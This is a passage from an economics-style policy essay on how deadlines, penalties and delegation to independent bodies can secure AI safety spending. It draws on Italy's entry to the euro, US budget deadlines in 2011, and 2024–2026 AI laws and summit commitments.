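Now suppose that both sides will suffer a penalty $P$ if neither has conceded by a certain date. If both concede on that date, they split the prize and get 6 each. Let $p$ be the probability that a side concedes at the deadline. Conceding brings 6 if the other side also concedes and nothing if it doesn't, so it is worth $6p$ on average. Holding out brings 12 if the other side concedes but costs $P$ if it doesn't. When both sides behave alike, each is unsure what to do only if the two choices are equally good:

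$$6p = 12p - P(1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{P}{P+6}$$

With a penalty of 18, each side concedes with probability 75%, and the chance that neither does is 1 in 16. Reducing that chance to 1 in 100 would take a penalty of 54, which is four and a half times the prize.

Doubts about the date weaken the deadline considerably. Suppose both sides think that, if neither concedes, there is a 2/3 chance that somebody will postpone the deadline and return them to the ordinary stalemate, which is worth zero to each. The expected penalty falls from 18 to 6, each side concedes only half the time, and the chance that neither concedes rises to 1 in 4. If they are right about the chance of postponement, the penalty also takes effect more often than it would with a firm deadline, in 1 case out of 12 instead of 1 out of 16, because the drop in concessions outweighs the postponements.

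A firm deadline also stops concessions in the last few months before it. With a penalty of 18, reaching the deadline is worth 4.5 to each side (6 multiplied by 75%), and each side loses 1 for every month it waits. Once the deadline is less than 4.5 months away, each side does better by waiting than by conceding. Both therefore hold out until the last day, when one or both will probably give in.

The deadline still helps despite that pause. Without one, the stalemate has about a 14% chance of lasting more than a year. With a firm deadline twelve months away, either side can concede during the first seven and a half months, or they can agree on the last day, and the chance that the year ends without agreement falls to about 2%. If both sides think there is a 2/3 chance of a postponement, it is about 6%.

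A lack of movement a month before a deadline doesn't show that the deadline has failed. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, note that Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) found that the two sides in a war of attrition make no concessions for a time before the deadline, then a burst of them when it arrives. They also describe a model by Yildiz in which overconfident negotiators wait until close to the deadline to agree, unless they are unsure when it will arrive.

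### When more time helps

In the testing-institute example, the two sides learn nothing useful by waiting, so the best deadline is the earliest one. Damiano and colleagues studied disputes in which the sides can learn something by waiting. In one of their examples, two firms must agree on a common technical standard for their industry. Each firm knows whether its own standard is good or poor but cannot prove it to the other. Both would benefit from a good standard, but each would earn extra if the industry adopted its own.

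A firm with a poor standard may therefore argue for it anyway. Suppose a good standard is worth 10 more to each firm than a poor one, and a firm gains an extra 4 if its own standard wins. A firm with a poor standard will prefer its own if it thinks its rival's is more than 60% likely to be poor too. Delay helps because it costs both firms money, so a firm with a poor standard may give in to avoid further losses, while one with a good standard holds out. The longer a firm holds out, the more likely its standard is good.

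If neither firm concedes by the deadline, a coin flip decides. As the date approaches, firms with poor standards stop conceding, as in the example above. Those that have learned enough to be fairly confident that the rival's standard is good are only stalling, and they concede at the last moment. Extending the deadline would then only add to the losses from delay. Those that still think the rival's standard is probably poor hold out to the end and let the coin flip decide. More time would help here, because some of them would concede during the additional months.

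When the conflict is moderate, the best deadline is the shortest one that still gets firms with poor standards to concede at the end. The firms should decide immediately if the conflict is very mild, because they would agree anyway, or if it is very severe, because waiting would waste too much.

The right deadline for safety spending therefore depends on what the parties disagree about. If developers and the government are only arguing over who should fund a testing institute, they gain nothing from another year of talks. But a very short deadline could make developers choose a poor standard if they disagree about which protections work and each has private test results.

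### Italy and the euro

In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, European governments agreed to start a single currency by January 1, 1999. A country that wanted to join had to keep its budget deficit within 3% of GDP, with limited exceptions, and meet conditions on debt, inflation, interest rates and its exchange rate. Government leaders would choose the first members in the spring of 1998, mainly using 1997 figures. Italy, whose deficit had been close to 12% of GDP in 1991, could not change the deadline or the deficit limit on its own.

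The figures below, as they stood in 2002, come from Visco's *Budget consolidation and economic reform in Italy 1996-2001*. The primary surplus is government revenue minus all spending except interest.

| Year | Deficit (% of GDP) | Interest payments (% of GDP) | Primary surplus (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 0.2 |
| 1992 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| 1993 | 10.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1994 | 9.3 | 11.4 | 2.1 |
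| 1995 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 1996 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| 1997 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| 1998 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 2001 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

Vincenzo Visco, the finance minister who had to raise the taxes, knew the decisions at first hand but also had reason to defend them. He recalls that until September 1996 Romano Prodi's government planned to reach 3% only in 1998, a year too late for the first group. Mario Monti, Italy's senior member of the European Commission, had attacked the government's plans that summer. European Voice reported that in his view Italy was "effectively renouncing full adherence to Europe". Several ministers, including Visco, reacted angrily.

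The Italian government changed its mind after a summit with Spain in mid-September. There it learned that only Italy and Greece would be left out of the euro because they had failed the tests rather than by choice. Within weeks the cabinet decided to try to meet the tests in 1997. It ruled out radical spending cuts for political reasons and lack of time, which left mostly tax increases. The journalist Andrew Gumbel reported that Prodi announced a package worth 63 trillion lire, including 13 trillion from a one-off "Europe tax".

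Few outsiders expected the plan to work. The International Monetary Fund forecast a deficit of 3.75% for 1997, according to The Independent, and an analyst at Lehman Brothers told European Voice that he expected 5%. The government added a second package in March 1997, but Gumbel (1997), in *Italy unveils its prescription for EMU status*, thought it looked more like accounting tricks than real cuts. Italy reported a deficit of 2.7% for the year and joined the euro with the first group.

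The deficit fell by 4.4 points in a single year, as interest payments fell by 2.1 points and the primary surplus rose by 2.3. Momigliano and Rizza, in *Temporary measures in Italy*, estimate that temporary measures contributed 1.4% of GDP in 1997, so the deficit would have been about 4.1% without them. They think it very unlikely that Italy would have joined the first group with a deficit above 3%.

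The euro tax, a 1997 surcharge on personal income tax, was small. Momigliano and Rizza put it at 0.24% of GDP, and the government refunded about two-thirds of it over the next two years. When Visco told parliament about the refund, he also revealed that a new tax would soon replace the old one, according to European Voice (1998).

Missing the deadline would have cost Italy far more than the tax. Its public debt was about 120% of GDP, so a one-point fall in interest rates would eventually save the government about 1.2% of GDP a year. In September 1996 its long-term rate was 9.4%, while the average in the three countries with the lowest inflation was 6.5%. Closing that gap would have saved roughly 3.5% of GDP a year once the government had replaced its old debt. In terms of the condition $qC \geq B$, the government risked a large and lasting loss if it missed the target, while the tax that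 helped it succeed was small and temporary.

As investors came to expect that Italy would join, they also lent to it at lower rates, which reduced its deficit and made membership more likely. The opposite could have happened if they had lost confidence.

### Whether the deadline caused the change

Other forces were already reducing Italy's deficit. A currency crisis in 1992 forced the government to cut spending and raise taxes, and the deficit fell by more than 4 percentage points of GDP between 1991 and 1995, before Italy had a serious plan to join the first group of euro countries. By 1997 every EU member except Greece reported a deficit of 3% of GDP or less. Britain, which was free to stay outside the euro, had reduced its deficit from nearly 8% in 1993 to about 2%. Recovery from the recession of the early 1990s explains part of the improvement in every country.

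Recovery doesn't explain why Italy brought its 3% target forward by a year. The government did so within weeks of learning that it would be left behind, and it made most of its extra effort in the one year whose figures counted. This is good evidence that the deadline affected when Italy acted, but weaker evidence that it affected how much Italy eventually did.

Italy's earlier attempts to bind itself had failed to control the deficit. It joined a European system of linked exchange rates in 1979, and in 1981 it ended its central bank's duty to buy unsold government bonds. Both steps were meant to discipline the government, but the deficit stayed between about 10% and 12% of GDP for the decade from 1981, and debt rose from 58% of GDP in 1980 to 98% in 1990. Neither step set a deadline for reducing the deficit or a consequence for missing it.

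Dyson and Featherstone (1996), in *Italy and EMU as a 'Vincolo Esterno'*, explain why some Italian officials wanted an outside constraint, or *vincolo esterno*. A small group of technical experts largely ran Italy's side of the Maastricht negotiations, with little involvement from ministers. These experts believed that the governing parties would never control public finances without pressure from abroad. Monetary union gave the experts more power at home. The final treaty affected Italy far more than Italian negotiators influenced its terms.

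According to Baccaro and D'Antoni's *Tying Your Hands and Getting Stuck?* (2022), Guido Carli, then treasury minister, similarly described the treaty in later years as a chance to liberalise the economy without an open fight with the country's largest parties. An outside constraint can thus help people who already want a reform but lack the votes for it. Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, the treasury minister in 1996, had wanted an early attempt all along, and he added a sentence to the June plan that let the government reconsider its timetable in the autumn. The summit with Spain gave him the support he needed.

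A company's research director who wants a larger safety budget might use an outside deadline in the same way. But if nobody with influence wants the spending, the company is more likely to look for the cheapest way to comply.

Baccaro and D'Antoni think the constraint also did damage. In their account, euro membership and years of tight budgets reduced demand for Italian goods and deepened the country's long stagnation. Average growth fell from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.1% in the 2000s. They also point out that interest rates also fell in Sweden, Denmark and Britain, which stayed out of the euro, so Italy would have had part of the saving anyway.

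Their main comparison is with Italy itself between 1993 and 1996, when its currency floated, exports grew quickly and debt began to stabilise. They admit that this period is an imperfect guide to what would have happened later, partly because Chinese competition was weaker then. Their argument does raise the problem that any commitment device may keep people bound after circumstances have changed. For example, a fixed share of compute for safety could become wasteful if researchers ran out of useful experiments.

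### What happened after Italy joined

Italy's fiscal discipline weakened after it joined the euro. Momigliano and Rizza found that the primary surplus fell from 6.6% of GDP in 1997 to almost nothing in 2006. Lower interest payments hid the change at first, and early budget estimates were consistently more favorable than later ones. The EU did not formally identify an excessive deficit until 2005. By then, groups that opposed taxes or depended on public spending had regained influence under Silvio Berlusconi's government, according to research that Baccaro and D'Antoni cite.

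How Italy met the deadline helps explain the relapse. The treaty required a low deficit in 1997, and the government achieved it partly with a tax it promised to repay. The government never settled who would bear the permanent cost of smaller deficits. In terms of the war of attrition, both sides accepted a temporary truce and resumed the fight when they no longer risked exclusion.

A relapse after securing a place in the euro was not inevitable. Belgium had also secured its place by 1999, when its public debt was about as large as Italy's relative to GDP. By 2006 Belgium had reduced its debt by about 25 percentage points of GDP, compared with 7 in Italy. Baccaro and D'Antoni attribute much of the difference to Belgium's faster growth. They calculate that at Belgium's growth rate, Italy's debt would have fallen to 90% of GDP by 2007 without any primary surplus.

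The governments had foreseen that discipline might weaken. In 1997, at Germany's urging, they adopted the Stability and Growth Pact, which kept the 3% limit in force after countries joined the euro. A country that stayed above the limit might have to deposit up to 0.5% of its GDP with the EU, and the deposit could later become a fine. For Germany in 2003, the maximum deposit was about €11 billion.

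Germany and France both exceeded the Stability and Growth Pact's deficit limit of 3% of GDP in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the European Commission asked the member states' finance ministers to take the next step towards penalties. The proposal failed to win the required majority, and the ministers suspended the procedure. Italy's finance minister, whose country had budget troubles of its own, chaired the meeting. In 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension, but it also held that the ministers did not have to adopt the Commission's proposals. The governments relaxed the pact in 2005.

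The penalty had been much easier to apply before countries joined the euro. A country that failed the test in 1998 would stay out unless the others voted to let it in. After it joined, the others could punish it only by voting for a penalty, and many of the ministers voting expected to need leniency themselves one day. In 2011 the EU tried to fix this by letting some penalties take effect unless a large majority voted against them. But the Commission still had to propose each penalty, and when Spain and Portugal missed their targets in 2016, it recommended fines of zero. In the pact's first 25 years, the EU did not fine any government for an excessive deficit.

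The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, found that governments had complied with the EU's numerical budget rules only slightly more than half of the time from 1998 onwards. Denmark and Sweden were among the most compliant countries, although they had kept their own currencies and the pact's fines applied only to euro members. France and Italy, which could be fined, were among the least compliant. A country's own politics therefore seem to have mattered more than the threat of a fine.

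The limit still influenced budgets. Economists at the International Monetary Fund compared actual deficits with an estimate of what they would have been without the rule. They found that more countries ended up close to 3%, with fewer large deficits but also fewer surpluses. Some governments seem to have treated the maximum as a target. A minimum share for safety spending could similarly lead developers that would have spent less to raise their spending to the minimum, and those that would have spent more to cut theirs to it.

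### Two American deadlines in 2011

In the summer of 2011 the US Treasury warned that it would be unable to pay all its bills after August 2 unless Congress raised the legal limit on federal debt. Republicans, who controlled the House of Representatives, demanded large spending cuts in return. President Obama and the Democrats wanted some of the savings to come from higher taxes. The two sides argued for months before reaching an agreement, which Obama signed on August 2.

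That agreement, the Budget Control Act, limited some government spending immediately and left the harder decisions to a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats. The committee had until November 23 to find $1.5 trillion of savings over ten years. To force a compromise, the law required automatic cuts if Congress failed to approve at least $1.2 trillion of savings. Half the cuts would come from defence, which mattered most to Republicans, and half from other programmes, many of which mattered more to Democrats.

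Republicans rejected the tax increases that Democrats wanted, and Democrats would not accept large cuts to health and pension programmes without those tax increases. The committee announced its failure two days before the deadline. Congress postponed the automatic cuts by two months, and Obama ordered $85 billion of them on March 1, 2013.

The deadline had clear weaknesses, although its failure alone would not prove that it was badly designed, since even the firm deadline in the worked example fails 1 time in 16. The cuts were not due to begin until January 2013, more than a year after the committee's deadline and after a presidential election that each party hoped to win. Members of Congress who refused to compromise would keep their salaries, and the law protected programmes such as Social Security from the cuts. Some Republicans also preferred deep defence cuts to any tax increase, so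 the penalty was smaller for them than its designers had assumed.

Both parties could also expect Congress to soften the penalty later, and it did. Its changes in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 relaxed the spending limits for every year from 2014 until the limits expired in 2021. In the worked example, expecting a softer penalty makes both sides more likely to hold out.

The penalty reduced spending in 2013, although its designers had hoped it would never take effect. It also cut programmes that had little to do with the dispute. The National Institutes of Health, which fund most public medical research in the United States, lost 5% of their budget, or about $1.55 billion. A government that sets a deadline to protect AI safety research should avoid this kind of automatic penalty, because it could cut the budget for that research.

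### Why some deadlines worked

The four deadlines differed in who could move them and in what would happen if nobody acted.

| Deadline | Who could move it | What would happen if nobody acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's entry into the euro, based on 1997 figures | Only the EU's governments together | Italy would stay out and probably pay higher interest | A reported deficit of 2.7% |
| The 3% limit after entry, tested in 2003 | The finance ministers | No penalty | France and Germany went unpunished |
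| US debt limit, August 2011 | Congress, by raising the limit | The Treasury could soon default | Agreement on the last day |
| US savings committee, November 2011 | Congress, by changing the law | Automatic cuts more than a year later | No agreement, and $85 billion of cuts in 2013 |

In the successful cases, missing the deadline would automatically and soon have caused a serious loss for the people making the decision. Italian ministers would have had to explain to voters why Spain had joined the euro and Italy had not, and members of Congress would have had to explain a default within days. The savings committee's deadline also carried an automatic penalty, but the penalty was distant and those it targeted could hope to escape it. France and Germany faced a potentially large fine, but it could be imposed only after a vote.

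Control over the date mattered too. The August 2 deadline worked because neither party could raise the debt limit alone, and House Republicans would not agree to raise it without a deal. Congress as a whole could have raised the limit at any time, so the deadline was not strictly an outside one. A deadline that rival AI developers could postpone only by unanimous agreement might bind them in a similar way, as long as at least one of them preferred to keep the date.

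Even a well-designed deadline produces only the result it tests. The treaty tested the deficit for a single year, and Italy met the target for that year. A deadline could therefore settle who will pay for an AI testing institute, or force a developer to hire its first security team. It is much less suited to keeping the institute funded or the team employed, because the threat ends when the date passes. Safety spending has to continue, so the deadline would need to recur every year with a new penalty for falling short. Lawmakers would also need to resist pressure to postpone it, which is difficult when the date is set in an ordinary law that they can amend, such as the EU's AI Act.

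## Deadlines in AI law and summit agreements

Since 2024, governments and companies have set several deadlines for AI safety work. Lawmakers moved two of the five due by late 2026, and about half of the companies missed another without penalty.

| Original date | Who set it | What was due | Maximum penalty | What happened | Who wanted a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Companies, at the Seoul summit | A published safety framework | None | 11 of 20 signatories published one | – |
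| August 2025 | European Union | Documents and risk controls for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue, from August 2026 | Took effect on time | European companies |
| January 2026 | California | A published safety framework that the developer follows | $1 million per violation | Took effect on time | The Trump administration |
| February 2026 | Colorado | Checks for discrimination by AI systems | $20,000 per violation | Moved to June 2026, then replaced | Technology companies and the governor |
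| August 2026 and August 2027 | European Union | Controls on high-risk systems | 3% of worldwide revenue | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | European companies, then the Commission |
| January 2027 | New York | A safety framework and incident reports | $3 million for a repeat violation | Not yet due | Technology companies and the Trump administration |

### Safety frameworks for the Paris summit

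Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds for intolerable risks from its models and explains how it would stay below them. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies agreed to release their thresholds before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. Four more companies signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows the last additions on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

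Only four companies had published frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Several more did so in the last days before the summit. Soon after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories, including ten of the original sixteen. Of the other nine, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had a framework that dealt with AI running on its own devices, and seven, including Mistral and Nvidia, had published nothing. One of the 11 frameworks was a draft from xAI, which the company promised to finish within three months and replaced after about six.

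The late rush fits the theory that people who expect to give way often wait until the last moment. Only one more signatory published a framework in the nine months after the summit. In November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had none, including all three Chinese ones, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The deadline probably did hurry some companies into publishing, since they would have been embarrassed to arrive in Paris with nothing. Companies that had accepted that embarrassment had no further reason to publish after the summit.

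The frameworks are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have done much better using existing practices. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

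Aviation is a hard standard for a young industry, as the researchers acknowledge, and they scored what the companies wrote rather than what they did. But vague commitments are hard to enforce. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken its word. The Seoul text had already allowed this kind of discretion. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes its promise to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". A deadline can get a document published on time and still leave its author free to decide how demanding it is.

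### Why Europe kept one date and moved another

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have had duties since August 2, 2025. They must document how they built their models. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

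A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Much of what companies had only promised in Seoul therefore became a legal matter in Europe. For the first year, the European Commission could not fine these developers. Since August 2026, it can fine them up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue, which would be nearly $1 billion for Anthropic at its revenue pace in the first half of 2026.

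The second group of duties covers high-risk systems. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and in August 2027 for AI that controls safety functions in products such as machines and medical devices. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk and the general-purpose duties. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, and the general-purpose duties began the next month. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, took effect in late July 2026, days before the first of them were due to begin. It gave companies 16 more months for software of the first kind and 12 more for AI in products. The US government had also been pressing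 the EU for looser rules.

The companies that asked for the delay were mostly European, which probably explains much of the difference. Thousands of European businesses build or use high-risk systems, and they can complain to 27 national governments. The general-purpose duties fall mainly on a few large developers, most of them American. The code of practice for general-purpose models was also ready before the deadline, although it appeared more than two months late, in July 2025, and one central office supervises those models. For high-risk systems, the necessary technical standards were unfinished, and some countries had not yet appointed national regulators.

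### When postponement is reasonable

The best argument for the delay is that standards were missing and some regulators had no staff. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the matching legal duties. The standards bodies had expected to finish in 2025 but didn't. A company preparing for August 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require, and might have paid for a testing process it later had to rebuild. Large companies can hire lawyers to manage that uncertainty, but small ones may withdraw a product. A regulator with no staff also can't answer companies' questions or treat them consistently.

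As in the model by Damiano and colleagues, extra time is valuable when people use it to learn. By the end of 2027, Europe's lawmakers could reasonably expect to know more about how to test a hiring system.

But after each postponement, companies have more reason to expect another. A business that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 got nothing for it, while a competitor that did nothing saved its money. People who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system also have to wait longer for protection. Several of the duties do not depend much on technical standards. A company can keep records of what its system does, or assign a competent person to oversee it, before the standards are finished. The EU could have started those duties on time and delayed only the rest.

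The causes of the delay could also recur. The standards bodies faced no penalty for being late, and neither did the governments that failed to appoint regulators. The Commission originally wanted the duties to begin a set time after the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed. Fixed dates make a better commitment because companies can plan for them and nobody gains a few months by slowing down the standards. But they will hold only if lawmakers refuse to amend them again, and lawmakers have now shown that they will make such changes in the final week.

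### Colorado, New York and Illinois

Colorado's AI law is an example of how postponing a law can lead to its loss. In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which was to apply from February 2026. The law would have made companies assess whether their systems discriminated in decisions about jobs, housing and loans, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) explains. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025, after talks between technology companies and consumer groups failed, the legislature moved the date to June 30, 2026.

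Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then sued to block the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled and about six weeks before the new date, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

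The lawsuits may have hastened the law's end, but Polis had wanted a weaker law from the beginning. The extra months gave him and the industry time to get one. If the law had applied in February, some companies would already have paid to comply, and they might have had less interest in its repeal.

The next state deadline is January 1, 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect. Illinois's SB 315 follows in 2028. Both resemble California's 2025 law on safety frameworks, which also requires developers to report critical incidents. Well before New York's deadline, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum fine for repeat violations down to $3 million from the $30 million the legislature had approved. A company tracking only effective dates would have missed this change, which cuts $C$ in the condition $qC \geq B$ by 90%.

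### How a federal law can cancel a state deadline

The EU and Colorado each postponed deadlines they had set themselves. Deadlines in US state laws face a second risk, federal preemption. The US Constitution places federal law above state law, so Congress can cancel a state's requirements even if the state's voters and legislators want to keep them. Preemption is harder to achieve than a postponement because Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. But a single act could cancel every state's deadlines, so a company that opposes several state laws would need to win only in Congress.

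The AI industry's allies have repeatedly tried to block state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

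The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify such laws. That review was still stalled in May 2026, about two months after it was due, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. No court had settled the question by late November.

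The White House has had more success with a letter. In February 2026 it told the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a state house committee without dissent, but it then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

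Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might contradict each other. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, told a December panel that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data needed to do it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports Schruers's view that the burden is heaviest for small businesses. The complaint is fair for website rules but much less persuasive for the most powerful models, because the three state laws are similar and apply mainly to companies that can afford to meet the strictest of them.

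In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Its transparency and audit requirements for large developers would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In theory, this gives both sides a reason to negotiate again, since the industry would lose its protection from state regulation and safety advocates would lose the federal audits. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He had already joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the freeze.

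### The FRONTIER Act after the 2026 elections

Obernolte and Trahan later moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It covers companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its requirements increase with company size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and a developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

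In return, states could no longer impose new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. The bill could therefore end New York's deadline soon after it arrives and Illinois's before it arrives.

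The bill gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the federal minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the summary lists no penalty for missing the deadline. The department's review of state laws has stalled, which is a reason to doubt that the official would finish on time. If the bill preempted state laws before the federal rules were ready, there could be a period when neither set of requirements was fully in force.

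According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The elections changed the bargaining, as Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19, Trahan published a new outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, an approach lawyers call floor preemption. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The existing bill expires with the old Congress in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass by then.

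A federal floor would remove most of the danger to the New York and Illinois dates, but judges would have to decide whether some state laws were more protective than the federal one. A state might, for example, require faster incident reports but weaker audits. The floor also would not stop a state from postponing its own deadline, as Colorado did.

It is uncertain whether any version can become law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, and four Republican senators just to overcome a filibuster. Public pressure might win some of those votes, since several Republicans have backed bills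 to restrain AI. But in early December lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should replace state ones, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The same deadlock protects the state deadlines from federal preemption. WilmerHale considers a broad preemption law unlikely because Democrats treat federal rules as a minimum, and Maria Cantwell, who is expected to lead the responsible Senate committee, opposes overriding the states. Over the next two years, the courts or the states' own legislatures are therefore more likely than Congress to block or change New York's and Illinois's deadlines.

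### Deadlines to comply and deadlines to spend

None of these deadlines requires anyone to spend a particular amount on safety. For developers, the Seoul commitments come closest, because signatories promised to assign "sufficient resources" to their internal systems for governing risk, but each company decides what is sufficient. The FRONTIER Act would use a company's spending on AI development to decide whether it counts as large, but would not require it to spend any set share of that on safety. For government, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have given the federal centre that tests AI models $300 million over three years, though later Congresses could have cut that sum.

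The AI deadlines require a document or procedure to be in place, and they affect spending only through the cost of complying. The euro's deadline, by contrast, required the government's accounts to meet a numerical target.

Those costs are poorly known. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. Because of the postponement, nobody can yet compare this forecast with what companies actually pay. Most of the money would go to documents, data checks and human supervision of particular products. This spending can protect people such as job applicants, but little of it would fund research on how to control more advanced models.

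An American industry estimate is even less informative about safety spending. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, Schruers's group, calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and provides almost no information about what developers spend to comply.

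Writing a safety framework costs the largest developers little, but doing what it promises can be expensive, as Anthropic's hiring for its own policy suggests. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own frameworks. But because developers write the frameworks themselves, the law gives them a reason to promise less. Legal minimums for a framework's contents, such as those in the EU's code of practice and the FRONTIER Act, reduce that incentive.

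A single $1 million penalty is trivial compared with the roughly $360 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in half a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a year-long violation could bring a $365 million fine, which is enough to influence a budget. A developer that published its framework, followed it and passed its audits could avoid the fine even if it had moved half of its safety researchers to other work, unless the framework said how many it would keep.

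## Handing the decision to an independent body

Someone has to set a safety budget every year, but a deadline forces only one decision. A developer or government that has promised the spending can also protect it by giving the yearly decision to people who won't share its temptation to cut. Governments have delegated interest rates to central banks for decades, so central banking has the best-developed theory of delegation and the longest record of its results.

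### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does

A government can create jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expected. Firms and workers learn to expect the extra inflation and build it into prices and wages, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no additional jobs. Promising low inflation does not help, because once firms and workers rely on the promise, the government has a reason to break it. This problem is called time inconsistency.

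In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. Such a banker is less tempted to surprise people with inflation, and people know this, so they ask for smaller wage rises. But the same banker does too little when the economy really needs help.

A small example with invented numbers shows the trade. Let $\pi$ be inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation people expect, and $y$ the percentage by which output is above or below normal. Output rises when inflation is higher than expected and falls after a shock $s$, such as a jump in the price of oil, so $y = \pi - \pi^e - s$. The government would like no inflation and output 2% above normal, and its loss is $\pi^2 + (y-2)^2$. A banker who gives inflation a weight of $b$ instead of 1 will choose

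$$\pi = \frac{2}{b} + \frac{s}{1+b}$$

Here $2/b$ is the average inflation that temptation causes, and $s/(1+b)$ is the extra inflation the banker accepts to soften a shock. Both shrink as $b$ grows. The table assumes shocks average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of 2. It leaves out a loss of 4, which is the same in every row because average output never exceeds its normal level.

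| Who decides | Weight on inflation | Average inflation | Part of a shock that hits output | Average loss to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 1 | 2% | Half | 6.0 |
| A conservative banker | 3 | 0.67% | Three-quarters | 2.9 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | Unlimited | 0% | All of it | 4.0 |

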